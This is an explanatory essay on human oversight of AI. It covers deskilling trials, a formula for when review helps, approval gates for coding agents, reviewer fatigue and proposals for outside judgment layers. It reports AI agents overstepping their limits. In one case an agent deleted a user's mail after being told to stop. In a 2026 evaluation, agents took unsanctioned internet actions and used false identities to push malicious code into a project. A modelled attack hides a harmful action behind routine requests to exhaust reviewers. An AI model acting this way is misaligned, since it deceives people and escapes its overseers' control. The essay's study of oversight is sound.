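A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before they used the AI and 27.2 percent after its removal, not a significant change. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI but showed no significant lasting gain or loss.

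The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That is reassuring for a hospital that stops using it, but less so for a reviewer who is expected to catch the AI's errors while using it every day.

Experiments outside medicine have also produced conflicting results. In a reading task in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost their AI help solved 76 percent of the remaining problems, compared with 89 percent for people who never had it. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm to later unaided work, and modest gains among less educated participants. Both measured performance soon after AI use, so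 they provide little evidence about a caseworker's skills after five years.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. Schlicker and colleagues think making physicians judge first might also preserve their skills, even though it did not improve accuracy in their trial. Both measures would take some of the time the AI was meant to save.

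### When review improves accuracy

Whether a reviewer improves on the AI depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review adds *e·d* to accuracy and takes away (1 − *e*)·*f*, so the overall change is

*e·d* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40 percent of its errors and overturns 1 percent of its right answers. In 10,000 decisions, the AI makes 200 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 80. But the reviewer also overturns 98 of the 9,800 right answers, so accuracy falls by 0.0018, or 18 decisions in 10,000.

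| AI errors (*e*) | Errors corrected (*d*) | Right answers overturned (*f*) | Net change per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 1% | 80 − 98 = −18 |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 120 − 98 = +22 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.5% | 80 − 49 = +31 |
| 10% | 40% | 1% | 400 − 90 = +310 |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 40 − 99 = −59 |

Small changes in a reviewer's habits can make review raise accuracy instead of lowering it, but raising accuracy gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI errs once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who corrects 40 percent of its errors will still lower accuracy by overturning more than about 4 in every 10,000 right answers. A caseworker who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, and so doesn't change accuracy.

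An *f* of 1 percent may be too low for difficult work. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was 90 percent accurate and the physicians using it were 81.5 percent accurate, so they must have rejected between about 10 and 21 percent of its right answers. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, most of the cardiologists' errors involved one hard-to-recognise form of the disease, and persisted even when the AI prompted the correct diagnosis. Sánchez also cites a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

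The formula compares human review only with the AI working alone. In the last heart-sound block, it shows a gain of 58 percentage points from the physicians' review, although they would have done better without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues say oversight could count as successful if people with the AI outperform the AI, or if they do no worse than people without it. An organisation should decide which standard to use before it claims that its human review is effective.

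The formula also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworker reviews 10,000 recommended refusals at the rates in the table's first row. The caseworker prevents 80 wrongful refusals but approves 98 people who do not qualify. Accuracy falls, but the review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least 23 percent worse than a wrongful payment, and many people would say it is much worse than that.

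All three numbers vary. Automation bias lowers *d*, as does approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. Loss of skill could lower *d* and raise *f*. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) suggests planting known errors among the cases and measuring the share that reviewers catch. That would estimate *d*, but a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. To estimate *f*, the agency would also need to plant cases that the AI got right.

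A sudden rise in *e* is hard to spot from a single case, so Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to monitor results across many patients. But hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, an external study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms.

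## Approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who uses an AI agent may have to approve dozens of small steps in a single task, whereas a caseworker who reviews benefit refusals makes one judgement per file. Most of the evidence about how people handle these approval requests comes from software development, where agents first became widely used.

### How an approval gate works

An *approval gate* is a point at which software holds an agent's proposed action until someone allows it. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, then proposes a command to download and install a package. The software that runs the agent checks this command against its rules. If a rule flags it, the developer sees the text of the command and clicks to approve or reject it. An approved command runs at once. After a rejection, the agent may look for another way to get the same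 result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, raises this problem.

An agent's permission rules determine how many approval requests a person sees. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, could at first read and search files freely but by default asked before running commands or modifying files. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, which limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The user can approve a step outside the sandbox once, or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the other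 720 would have interrupted the user.

Some gates use a classifier, a model that evaluates each action in context. Claude Code's classifier blocks risky actions without involving the user and hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Agents that operate a web browser or a desktop can have the same kind of gate. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends showing users the agent's plan before it starts and letting them pause it or take over. OpenAI's Operator, for example, let users take control of the browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

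An approval gate only works if software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, so it could not block the deletions.

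The approver is usually the person who gave the agent its task. They therefore want the task finished, and every rejection delays it. They can stop an action before it happens, which an outside inspector rarely can. But they often see only the text of a command and have to work out its effects.

### How often users approve

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

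A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. In OpenAI's sample, an automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 713 of the 720 requests, or 99 percent. The relevant measure is how people respond to dangerous requests.

Anthropic tested human approval of AI agents' actions with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

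Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also risked little, since they were not working on their own code. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

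Yan got a much better result from 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach. They had an easier job than Anthropic's testers, with plain-language descriptions, only 18 decisions, and a high share of actions worth rejecting. Their approval rate also varied widely by action, with 88 percent approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 21 percent approving a public post about the user's travels.

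Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw fewer requests, about 11 on average, but the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action individually. Fewer requests therefore do not necessarily make people more careful with each one.

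### Experience and attention

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the figure is over 40 percent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

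People seem to interrupt AI agents mostly to correct their work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34 percent said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

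In the same survey, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among everyone else, which was not a significant difference. Reading the finished code is a poor substitute for checking actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

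Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. The developers reported their own habits, so the results cannot show that awareness causes carelessness.

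*Approval fatigue* is only one of the reasons people approve bad actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a short command to run a script looks routine, but the request does not show the script, which may be dangerous.

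Even people who check an agent's work closely can miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but missed hidden defects because they never produced the evidence that would have exposed them. Their confidence was about the same whether or not a task's defects were easy to find. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, similarly found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

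### Supporting the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues think the design of agents is largely to blame. They summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to do their own work while checking an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Most of these need no correction, so the user's attention drifts and their skills get less practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails.

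Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. Developers can treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce more of it, and those agents will be even harder to oversee. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened in a deployed coding agent.

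Some proposed remedies change the software. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the user can judge related actions together. It could also ask users for their own view before showing its recommendation, or ask what assumption their approval depends on.

The organisation that uses the agent could also rotate reviewers, limit their shifts, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for sheer output. When reviewers miss errors planted to test them, it could give them a break or retraining. It could separate roles so that the person approving an action does not benefit from it.

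The evidence for these measures is mixed. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected the line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action, which fits the idea of giving reviewers something concrete to check. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This may be because people think harder about larger decisions, but they could also be rejecting safe plans because they want the work done differently. Asking people to judge first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several remedies together but have not tested the combination.

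They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a long plan is still unfolding. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because a tired user may not read them or may trust a wrong one. They admit that their proposals add friction that users may dislike, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

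Improving reviewers' working conditions is an alternative to using outside observers, because it keeps the reviewer inside the operation. Separating roles makes review somewhat more independent, but a colleague with no stake in the task still has the same employer. The employer also has to support these measures. Breaks, rotation and slower approvals use up time that the agent was supposed to save, and a company under pressure to deliver may drop them first. An outside body could at least check some of the results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

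### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026) shows this with a simple model in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically and the rest go to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

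The reviewer starts out perfect and stays that way up to a capacity *C*. After that, each further request makes them less reliable. If *ℓ* is the number of requests so far, the chance that they catch a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. At the 45th request, they are 20 over capacity, so the chance of catching a dangerous action is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 60 percent. It falls to 20 percent by the 65th request and stays there.

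A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard runs it automatically or a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Once the reviewer is over capacity, each extra harmless request lowers the chance of catching the next dangerous one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or an outright block.

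| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer's capacity is 25, the safest policy sends them 80 of the 125 actions, and about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones get through. If the reviewer sees all 125, about 47 dangerous ones get through.

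An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. Suppose a cautious guard sends the reviewer 88 percent of 50 routine actions. The malicious action is then the 45th request and has a 40 percent chance of being approved. A guard that sends only 26 percent of routine actions makes 13 requests before the malicious one, so the reviewer is still fresh. The attacker can overcome this too by adding routine actions, but needs about twice as many before the reviewer starts making mistakes.

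These results come from a model, not a study of human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says the main finding follows directly from that assumption. The model also has no breaks and no second reviewer to take over when the first gets tired. The harm depends on the order of requests. If all the harmless requests came last, reviewing them would cause none, but an agent's requests normally come up in the order of its work.

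Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up, as Turan's model predicts. But even early in a session they caught only about 17 percent, whereas a fresh reviewer in the model catches them all. Fatigue might explain the later fall to 5 percent, but not the low rate at the start. Sending such reviewers fewer requests would help a little, but would not make them a reliable safeguard.

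### The incident of July 2026

Human reviewers did much better in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI was running a cybersecurity challenge for agents on simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to test the limits of what the models could do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

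AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. It counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

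The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to when he spotted the code and posted a public warning (Reuters, 2026). Accounts run by the agent insisted that Demir was wrong. He began to doubt his accusation, but stood by it after checking it with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The maintainer then rejected the code for security reasons.

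The approval gate worked, even against active deception, but the conditions were very different from those of a developer clicking through requests. The maintainer and Demir had a specific piece of code to examine and no stake in the agent finishing its task. Neither worked for AISI, which operated the agent. The incident therefore supports human review, but it is weak evidence for relying on users to approve their own agents' actions. It also supports outside observation, although these outsiders were there by luck and could see only what the agent had made public.

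AISI could see far more and could stop all the runs. It did so within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring this evaluation in real time. It is now building one that can flag or block actions as they happen, and plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI also warns against taking too much comfort from the outcome, because in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

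## The argument for a judgment layer outside the AI provider

The student who spotted the malicious code in July 2026 was an outside observer by chance. Sawaf wants to make outside observation permanent by sending everything an AI system receives and produces through a check that its provider does not control. Sawaf's paper, a preprint submitted to *AI and Ethics* in May 2026, makes a conceptual argument and presents no experiment or working system. The argument is directed mainly at the provider, the company that both develops a model and decides whether it is safe, so applying it to a human reviewer requires further reasoning.

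### Sawaf's premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judging requires a judge who is distinct from the party under judgment.
2. All current AI governance depends on the provider's cooperation, which becomes less reliable as threats become more severe.
3. An evaluator that shares a system's substrate, the computing base it runs on, fails when the system fails.
4. However capable a mechanism is, it is legitimate only if someone independent can verify its claims about what it did.

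Sawaf concludes that whatever judges an AI system must sit outside both the system and the company that runs it.

To support the first premise, Sawaf compares governing to refereeing, auditing and licensing. On this view, a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing at all. Some activities still count when people or machines perform them on themselves, as when a self-driving car carries its passengers, but Sawaf thinks governing is not one of them.

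The claim about cooperation covers three kinds of governance. Providers do their own safety work, and in frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy they set the danger thresholds, run the tests and decide whether to release the model. Regulators and auditors work from outside but rely mostly on what providers report. Economists have proposed incentive schemes, such as Roland Fryer's menu of regulatory burdens, from which each firm would choose the one that suits its risks. Sawaf objects that a firm can refuse to choose, and that it cannot disclose a fault it has not noticed.

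### The cross-spectrum test

Sawaf judges these arrangements with a *cross-spectrum test*, which places AI threats on a line from contained harms to broad ones. Harms at the point of use, such as a vulnerable person acting on false advice, are near the contained end. Deliberate misuse, such as a disinformation campaign or the hijacking of a model, is in the middle. AI systems that take consequential actions no human has approved are at the broad end. An arrangement passes only if it is adequate everywhere on the line.

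Sawaf illustrates this with a newspaper report about OpenAI's announcement that it would allow adult content for age-verified users, despite alarm among its own safety staff. An age check addresses the immediate harm, that children might see the material. But no outside body reviewed the decision to widen what the system was allowed to do.

According to Sawaf, no current framework passes the test. This standard is harsh, since a lock on the front door is worth having even though it doesn't prevent fires. Societies usually deal with a range of dangers through several partial safeguards, which could pass the test together if each covered what the others missed. Sawaf rules this out because all the existing safeguards rely on the provider's cooperation. The argument therefore depends mostly on that premise, and the test adds little by itself.

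Sawaf's own proposal also has difficulty meeting the test because it does not cover models that people run locally or in isolated environments, which Sawaf leaves to software distribution and terms of use. Someone who downloads a model and uses it to write disinformation is in the middle of the spectrum, but the proposed layer would not receive any of the text.

### The layer between system and user

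Sawaf calls the proposal a "discrete judgment intermediate". A user's prompt would pass through the layer before reaching the AI system, and the system's response or action would pass through it before reaching the user or taking effect. Governments would write the layer's main rules on behalf of their citizens. Outside parties could inspect the layer's decisions instead of taking the operator's word for them.

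As proposed, this overseer would be strong on nearly every measure. It would answer to a body other than the operator, receive all the traffic, be able to block any of it, and work as fast as the system. Sawaf leaves open which bodies would run it, how they would get their authority and how countries would coordinate, and does not say who would pay.

A judgment layer in the communication channel would have less complete access than it appears to. Sawaf criticises regulators for working on a system's outputs instead of the processes that produce them, and says that serious oversight has to reach the reasoning inside. But the layer would also work from prompts and outputs. It would receive them much sooner than a regulator does, which is valuable, but as described it would not reveal why the model produced those outputs. Sawaf promises the technical details in a companion paper.

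The layer would also create risks. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and unfinished inventions, and a second organisation would receive all of this. A government that writes the layer's rules could use them to block criticism of itself. If the layer crashed, the AI service would have to either stop for everyone or run unchecked. If many providers used the same layer, one bug could remove the check on all of them, which is known as a common-cause failure.

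Some less intrusive designs keep the outside check but move it out of the channel. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes two programs, an "Inspector" that looks for breaches of the rules and a "Mechanic" that repairs them. The developer could own the Mechanic while an auditor or regulator owned the Inspector, so that the outsider could check compliance without access to confidential parts of the system. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), regulators, auditors and affected people have access to the controls through records, such as the logs that the AI Act requires, but do not operate them. These designs expose less private information, but an observer who works from records will often learn of harm only after it has happened.

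### No one should judge their own cause

Sawaf's first premise is a version of the old legal maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, that no one should judge their own case. A Roman imperial decree laid it down in 376 AD. English courts have sometimes applied it very strictly. In 1852, the House of Lords disqualified the Lord Chancellor from a case because he owned shares in the canal company involved, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him.

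The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule thinks the maxim is a half-truth. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) points out that many American legislators set their own pay and draw their own electoral districts. Federal judges decide cases about judicial salaries. Many government agencies write rules, investigate breaches and then decide the cases they have brought. Sometimes there is no alternative. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) describes the American doctrine that a judge may hear a case despite a conflict of interest if virtually every other available judge has the same conflict.

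For Vermeule, therefore, showing that an arrangement breaks the maxim is never enough. One must also ask whether the conflict of interest can be avoided and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm, since an impartial judge may cost more, know less or be less motivated. AI companies can avoid the conflict by letting outsiders judge their models, but expertise is a harder problem. Sawaf answers that outsiders can be given deep access, but access to a model doesn't give them the experience of having built it.

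Vermeule adds that some remedies leave the decision with the body that already makes it. The framers of the US Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members, but required a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not abuse the power. A legislature could likewise let an AI company decide when to release a model, but make it publish its reasons and pay for any harm. That would be close in spirit to Laux's institutionalised distrust.

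Sawaf accepts that providers' safety frameworks are good internal risk management and denies only that they are governance. Even if that is right, changing the label would not change how much harm the frameworks prevent. To establish that society needs something more, Sawaf has to use the other premises to show that letting providers judge themselves leads to bad decisions or wrongs the people affected.

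Sawaf also argues from experience that courts, financial audit, bank supervision, drug approval and professional licensing all had to learn to separate the judge from the judged. These precedents are more mixed than the paper suggests. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and the evidence on pollution auditors, discussed below, suggests that such payment matters. The international Basel rules let banks use their own models to calculate some of the capital they must hold, once a supervisor approves them. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve a drug, but relies largely on trials that the manufacturer designs and pays for.

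Licensing is also an awkward example because in *Bonham's Case* of 1610, a leading precedent for the maxim, the judge Edward Coke objected to a licensing body. London's college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised without its licence, and it apparently kept part of the fines. Coke complained that this made the college's censors judges, ministers and parties at once.

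In audit, banking and medicine, then, an outside body has a decisive say and a legal right to information, but still depends on the industry for money, models or data. These precedents are good support for letting outsiders judge AI companies, weaker support for the degree of separation Sawaf wants, and hardly any support for a checkpoint in the middle of ordinary business, since bank supervisors do not approve each loan. Sawaf acknowledges that the older institutions work slowly, and replies that slow checks are no use against a system that acts at machine speed. That may be true of an agent that runs thousands of commands an hour, but a slower check would often be enough for the benefits agency, where rent may not be due for weeks.

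### Dependence on the provider's cooperation

Sawaf's main evidence that governance depends on cooperation is a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No provider paused, but the letter was only a request, so it is poor evidence about what happens when a law applies.

The AI Office can inspect and fine a company without its agreement, so Sawaf overstates the problem in saying that the AI Act reaches only as far as the provider's cooperation. Sawaf's claim that regulators cannot watch a system as it runs is more convincing. Heavier fines would not change that unless the law also gave regulators a way to see inside the system.

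The judgment layer also needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider controls the system. Someone has to connect the layer to that system and make sure that no traffic bypasses it, so either the provider agrees or the law compels it. A law that can compel a company to connect an outside layer could also compel it to give inspectors live access or to choose from Fryer's menu, so the strictness of the law matters more than Sawaf allows. A layer would still have one advantage, since its operator would no longer have to wait for the provider's reports once it was connected.

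### Failing together

If a model checks its own answers against a written set of principles and its understanding of those principles drifts, its answers and its checks can go wrong in the same direction. Sawaf allows that self-evaluation could be reliable if the evaluator's failures were independent of the system's, or if the evaluator were as separate from the system as a thermostat is from the room it measures, but a model judging itself meets neither condition.

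This is the most convincing premise, but it applies to fewer cases than Sawaf needs. "Substrate" could mean the model, the computers or the company, and these can vary separately. A provider can check a model with a different model, or with fixed rules that involve no model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that a closed loop of models certifying other models loses the independence that makes checking informative. But varied checks can restore much of that independence if someone measures it instead of assuming it. This is especially true of deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input. A company could do at least some of this in-house.

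An outside layer could also fail in the same ways as the model it checks. Sawaf describes it as a "layer of intelligence", so it would presumably use AI to judge whether a response is harmful. If its operator licensed a model from the same provider, or trained one on similar data, both models might miss the same danger. Moving the check to another organisation would make that organisation responsible for it without necessarily preventing these shared errors.

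### Capability and legitimacy

In Anthropic's test, its classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Sawaf could accept this result and still object that Anthropic built the classifier, ran the test and published the results. An auditor on a company's payroll cannot audit it independently, however skilled the auditor is. Similarly, the Lords disqualified the Lord Chancellor because of his shares, without finding any fault in his reasoning.

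Verification is valuable, but it is an odd definition of legitimacy. Suppose the benefits agency keeps perfect records, and inspectors confirm that it refused exactly the claims it says it refused. If no statute permitted its grounds for refusal, it still acted without authority. A jury deliberates in secret and gives no reasons, so nobody can verify how it reached its verdict. Many people still accept its right to decide, because the law authorises it, the trial follows a fair procedure and the defendant can appeal.

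*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) surveys several other philosophical accounts of legitimate authority. John Rawls held that those in power must be able to justify themselves with reasons that citizens can follow. David Estlund warned against the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone a right to rule. His warning supports Sawaf's point that capability is not enough, but it applies equally to the experts who would run the layer. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and people can judge this from its track record, which an untested layer does not have.

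Sawaf's design includes some authorisation, since governments would write the rules, and some openness, since outsiders could inspect the decisions. But Sawaf describes no way for users to appeal when the layer blocks a harmless request. Someone refused help with a medical question might care more about being able to appeal than about whether outsiders can inspect the logs.

### From the provider to the caseworker

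Sawaf's main target is the AI provider, which in this case is the software company, while the caseworker works for the benefits agency. Sawaf also says that the judgment layer must not answer to whoever operates the AI system, which would rule out the agency too. But to show that the caseworker is an inadequate overseer, the argument also needs the premise that a reviewer's judgment counts as the operator's own when the operator hires the reviewer, sets the workload and supplies the information.

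*Signals in the Noise* (2026) offers some support for a judgment layer outside the AI provider. It argues that oversight breaks down when an organisation keeps people in the process but makes real scrutiny impossible, through a fast pace, missing data or a culture that rewards speed. It cites reports of military officers who approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. The operator had made the important choices before the officers reviewed the targets.

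Even with the extra premise, Sawaf's argument applies only partly to the caseworker. They can be a separate judge of the model's recommendation, which a different company's software produced, but not of the agency's decision to use that software or its policy on refusals. Their employer made both, so the caseworker would be judging their own cause.

A caseworker does not share the model's substrate either, so a power cut or a corrupted file does not damage the caseworker's memory of the benefit rules. But people who see an AI's answers can still pick up its errors, as the physicians did in the heart-sound trial. How much their errors depend on the AI's has to be measured, and it varies with the task, the screen and the person. Sawaf's claim that failures are correlated "by construction" therefore does not apply to the caseworker, and changing the caseworker's employer would not by itself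 remove the correlation.

The premise about verification carries over best. In the Uber case, staff may have reviewed every decision carefully, but the company could not produce evidence of this that satisfied the court for three of the four drivers. An outside inspector could ask the benefits agency for the same kind of evidence, such as results from tests with planted errors, reversal rates and notes of conversations with claimants. The premise therefore supports having an outsider verify the caseworker's reviews, but gives no reason to remove the caseworker.

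### Who would watch the layer

If a provider needs an outside judge, the outside judge may need one too. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) takes up the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who would guard the guards. He observes that if each guard needs another, the result is an infinite regress. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Vermeule quotes, draws a related conclusion about courts. Unless the chain of appeals is endless, someone has the last word and rules on the acceptability of their own view.

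Hurwicz thought the regress could end. Some people enforce rules honestly because they believe in them, and a sensible society tries to make such people judges. Elections also help, since voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption. Even selfish officials may enforce the rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation that also advanced their own careers.

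Guards can also watch each other in a circle. In Hurwicz's example, the first of three guards looks after some treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. This works only if being watched makes a guard honest, and it fails if all three agree to split the treasure.

The provider, the body that runs the judgment layer, and a court or auditor might form a circle of checks. The provider would have a strong motive to complain when the layer blocked too much, since blocked requests would drive customers away. It would have much less reason to complain when the layer let something dangerous through. Others would need to watch for that, such as people harmed by the system, journalists, or researchers with access to the layer's records. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances on a larger scale,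 among people, the state, businesses and AI systems.

Vermeule is more doubtful about such schemes. James Madison hoped that ambition in one branch would counteract ambition in another, but Vermeule finds no mechanism that makes officials defend their institution's interests over their party's. Formal independence can also be fragile. In 2011, Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of an independent commission that drew electoral districts, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party. A government that appointed the head of an AI judgment body could similarly remove that person after an unwelcome decision.

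Gaube and colleagues accept that staff, managers, organisations, regulators and governments are each one level of a larger oversight system. In a democracy, voters are at the top, as in Hurwicz's account. But voters and regulators have to understand enough to notice a failure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), also by Rost, argues that disclosure can remedy ordinary corporate secrecy but stops working when an AI system becomes much more capable than those overseeing it. An open record of the layer's decisions would then be of limited use, because nobody could tell which were wrong.

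Hurwicz also mentions checks that need no guard, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Several engineers have proposed similar checks for AI agents.

### AgentBound

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a checkpoint that examines an agent's action before it happens. Ordinary access controls establish who the agent is and what it may use. AgentBound also checks whether the agent should take a particular action now. For instance, an agent may have permission to issue refunds, although its owner wants a manager to approve large ones.

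The checkpoint consults three sources:

- the permissions that the owner delegated to the agent
- a "constitution", a signed set of rules in which the owner says how the agent should behave
- a contract from the website or service, which states what the action does and whether it is reversible

Each source leads to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the most restrictive verdict applies. In one example, an advertising agent proposes to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the constitution requires review, so the campaign waits for a human to approve it. AgentBound then issues a signed receipt that identifies the exact version of each rule it applied. An auditor can later rerun the decision and check that the verdict is the same.

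This design is more concrete than Sawaf's, but it provides a different kind of separation. The checkpoint is separate from the agent, but the agent's owner supplies the constitution and could also run the checkpoint. Kaul and colleagues leave rules shared with regulators to future work. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the checkpoint or its signing keys, and that the agent cannot bypass the checkpoint. They have designed a benchmark to measure, among other things, the share of violations that escape, but have not yet reported results.

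### Independent attestation

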